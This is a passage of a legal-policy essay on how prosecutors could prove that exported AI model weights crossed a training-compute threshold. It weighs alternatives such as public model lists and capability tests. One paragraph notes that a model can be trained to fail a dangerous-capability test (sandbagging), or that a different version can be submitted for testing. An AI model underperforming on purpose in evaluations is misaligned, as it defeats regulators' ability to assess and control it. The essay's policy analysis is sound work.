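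A prosecutor with the developer's records could estimate training compute more precisely than Epoch AI's margins suggest. Epoch works mostly from public information, and its rating applies to the least certain of three values (training compute, number of parameters and amount of data), so the compute figure may be more certain than the rating implies. Without the developer's records, the margins are a fair guide to what prosecutors could prove, and only a very large model would be safely above the threshold. A judge might exclude a weaker estimate altogether, because federal judges consider a method's known error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert testimony.

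The EU can tolerate a 30 percent error because its threshold mainly determines who must notify the Commission and manage risks. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^26 operations when the true count is 9 × 10^25 has followed the guidelines. If American prosecutors used the same report to charge the developer with illegally exporting the weights, the charge would concern an item that was not controlled.

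### Replies in favour of the comparison with chips

Supporters of the comparison can say that only a few companies train models on this scale, so investigators would know where to look. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* supports this for the very largest models. It forecasts that, at any time, about 14 to 16 models will have been trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

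A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. The same forecast's median is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, about 84 of them below 10^26. If models near the threshold were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale at that density, about 20 would be close enough for a 30 percent error to put them on the wrong side of it. Epoch AI also points out that models far behind the frontier are less likely to have public documentation, so the models above an old threshold would become harder to identify.

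The best argument that such a charge could be proved is that developers plan and record their compute. An American company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so a grand jury can demand its logs. A developer that had told the European Commission its model took 3 × 10^26 operations would struggle to persuade an American jury that the figure was 9 × 10^25, even though the EU and American counting rules differ. If an employee stole the weights, the developer would be the victim and would probably help. It might object to revealing the model's design in open court, but a judge can restrict who sees the details, and chip-hours reveal less about the design than parameters and data do.

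This reply does not work for every defendant. A foreign laboratory's records may be beyond the reach of an American grand jury. Under 4E091, a company that trained on another developer's outputs might have had to add that developer's secret training-compute count, which its own logs would not contain. BIS did not make keeping training logs a condition of the entry, so a small company might have deleted them for ordinary reasons.

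It is less certain that most controlled models would be well above the threshold. A case about a model as large as Grok-3 could succeed despite sizeable errors in the compute estimate, but some of Anthropic's 2026 models may have been just below the threshold. Enforcement would also give developers a reason to stay just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to stay under the chip limits. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would have obeyed the law, but an estimate only 6 percent too high would make it look guilty.

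A developer could have removed much of this uncertainty by asking BIS for an official classification of its weights before exporting them. If BIS said that 4E091 covered the weights and the developer exported them without a licence anyway, the ruling would be strong evidence of wilfulness, and the figures in the developer's application would help prove the amount of training compute. But a developer planning to break the law would be unlikely to ask. A ruling would also cover only the version that the developer described, not one that a customer trained further, and a private ruling would give no notice to anyone else.

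Weights are therefore similar enough to chips for some prosecutions to succeed. The government could probably prove the training compute in a case against an American developer that kept good logs and trained a model with several times 10^26 operations. It would have much more difficulty if the model were near the threshold, or if the defendant had stolen the weights from a foreign laboratory that would not cooperate. The chip cases are not evidence to the contrary, because the government can establish an H100's TPP without help from its buyer or seller.

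### Three alternatives

Congress or BIS could define the controlled weights in other ways:

| Method | Notice to exporters | Proof at trial | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Clear to a developer with good records, poor for others | Needs the developer's records | Stop just below it or train more efficiently |
| List of named models | Clear once public | Compare the file with the developer's copy | Export before listing, or distil a new model |
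| Tested capability | Clear if the test is exact | Test the weights themselves | Train the model to fail the test |
| Compute presumption that the defendant may rebut | Depends on the fact that triggers it | Easier only if jurors can soundly infer the count | Stay below the trigger |

**A list of named models** would work like the Entity List, but with models instead of companies. BIS could control "the weights of model X and any model derived from them". The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic also named particular models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the European Commission can designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

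Anyone could read a public list of controlled models, including a broker who knew nothing about training compute. At trial, an expert would compare the seized file with the developer's copy. If the two matched exactly, the expert could identify the model within minutes. Rounded or lightly fine-tuned weights would still closely resemble the original, but a distilled model might share none of its weights, so BIS would have to define "derived" carefully.

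The main weakness of a list is delay. A developer could export a new model before BIS listed it, and BIS could hardly list a secret model without revealing that it existed. BIS could privately tell the developer to get a licence, as the government did with Nvidia's H20 chip, but a thief would not have been notified. A list would also give officials more power. BIS would decide which models deserved control, and jurors would decide only whether the file was one of them. ECRA also limits the usual ways of challenging BIS's decisions in court.

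**A tested capability** is the alternative most like TPP, because an expert can measure it on the item itself. BIS could control closed weights that pass a specified test, for example by completing at least 50 of 100 cyberattack tasks. The government could then test seized weights without knowing how they were trained.

A benchmark score is less stable than a chip's speed. Erben and colleagues note that scores change with the wording of the prompt and the approach to reasoning, and that a model may fail a task it is capable of because of how it was tested. An exporter testing in good faith might find that a model completes 40 tasks, while a better-funded government laboratory gets it to complete 60. BIS would have to specify the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation, or guilt could depend on how hard the prosecution's experts tried. Even then, the score would have a margin of error.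 A model with a 50% chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks would usually score between 40 and 60.

A fixed test is also easier to cheat. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit one version for testing and export another. Erben and colleagues suggest using a varied set of benchmarks and standard testing rules to reduce some of these problems. Keeping the test questions secret would make cheating harder, but honest exporters would be less able to check their own models.

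One form of compute presumption would follow the EU's AI Act in letting the developer rebut a presumption of danger. Congress could control the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but let a defendant escape conviction by proving that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to put the burden of proving a defence on the defendant. Such a defence would protect the exporter of a harmless video generator, but prosecutors would still have to prove how many operations the training used.

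A legal presumption would make the number of training operations easier to prove. Prosecutors would show that the developer used, say, 70 million H100-hours, and the law would presume that training had reached 10^26 operations unless the defendant produced logs to the contrary. But the Constitution requires the government to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so a judge could not order jurors to accept that presumption. At most, the judge could tell jurors that they were free to make the inference, and only if it was sound. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a presumption that a gun found with a person convicted of a violent crime had reached him through interstate commerce, because possession did not show where the gun had come from.

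An inference from 70 million H100-hours would be unsound too, because the total could be anywhere from 0.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations at utilisations of 20 to 60 percent. An inference from 200 million hours would be much safer, since even 20 percent utilisation gives 1.4 × 10^26, provided the developer used the chips for training that counted. Congress could avoid the presumption by making chip-hours the test. BIS already uses a hardware measure, aggregate TPP, in its November 2026 rule on data centres. A breach of a limit on chip-hours would be easier to prove than a breach of a limit on operations, but developers could get more training out of the same hours by raising utilisation.

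A public list is the best of these for criminal cases, because it gives the clearest notice and usually requires the simplest proof. BIS could still use compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide which to list. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to study. An error of 30 percent would matter less at that stage, because officials could correct it before anyone faced a charge.
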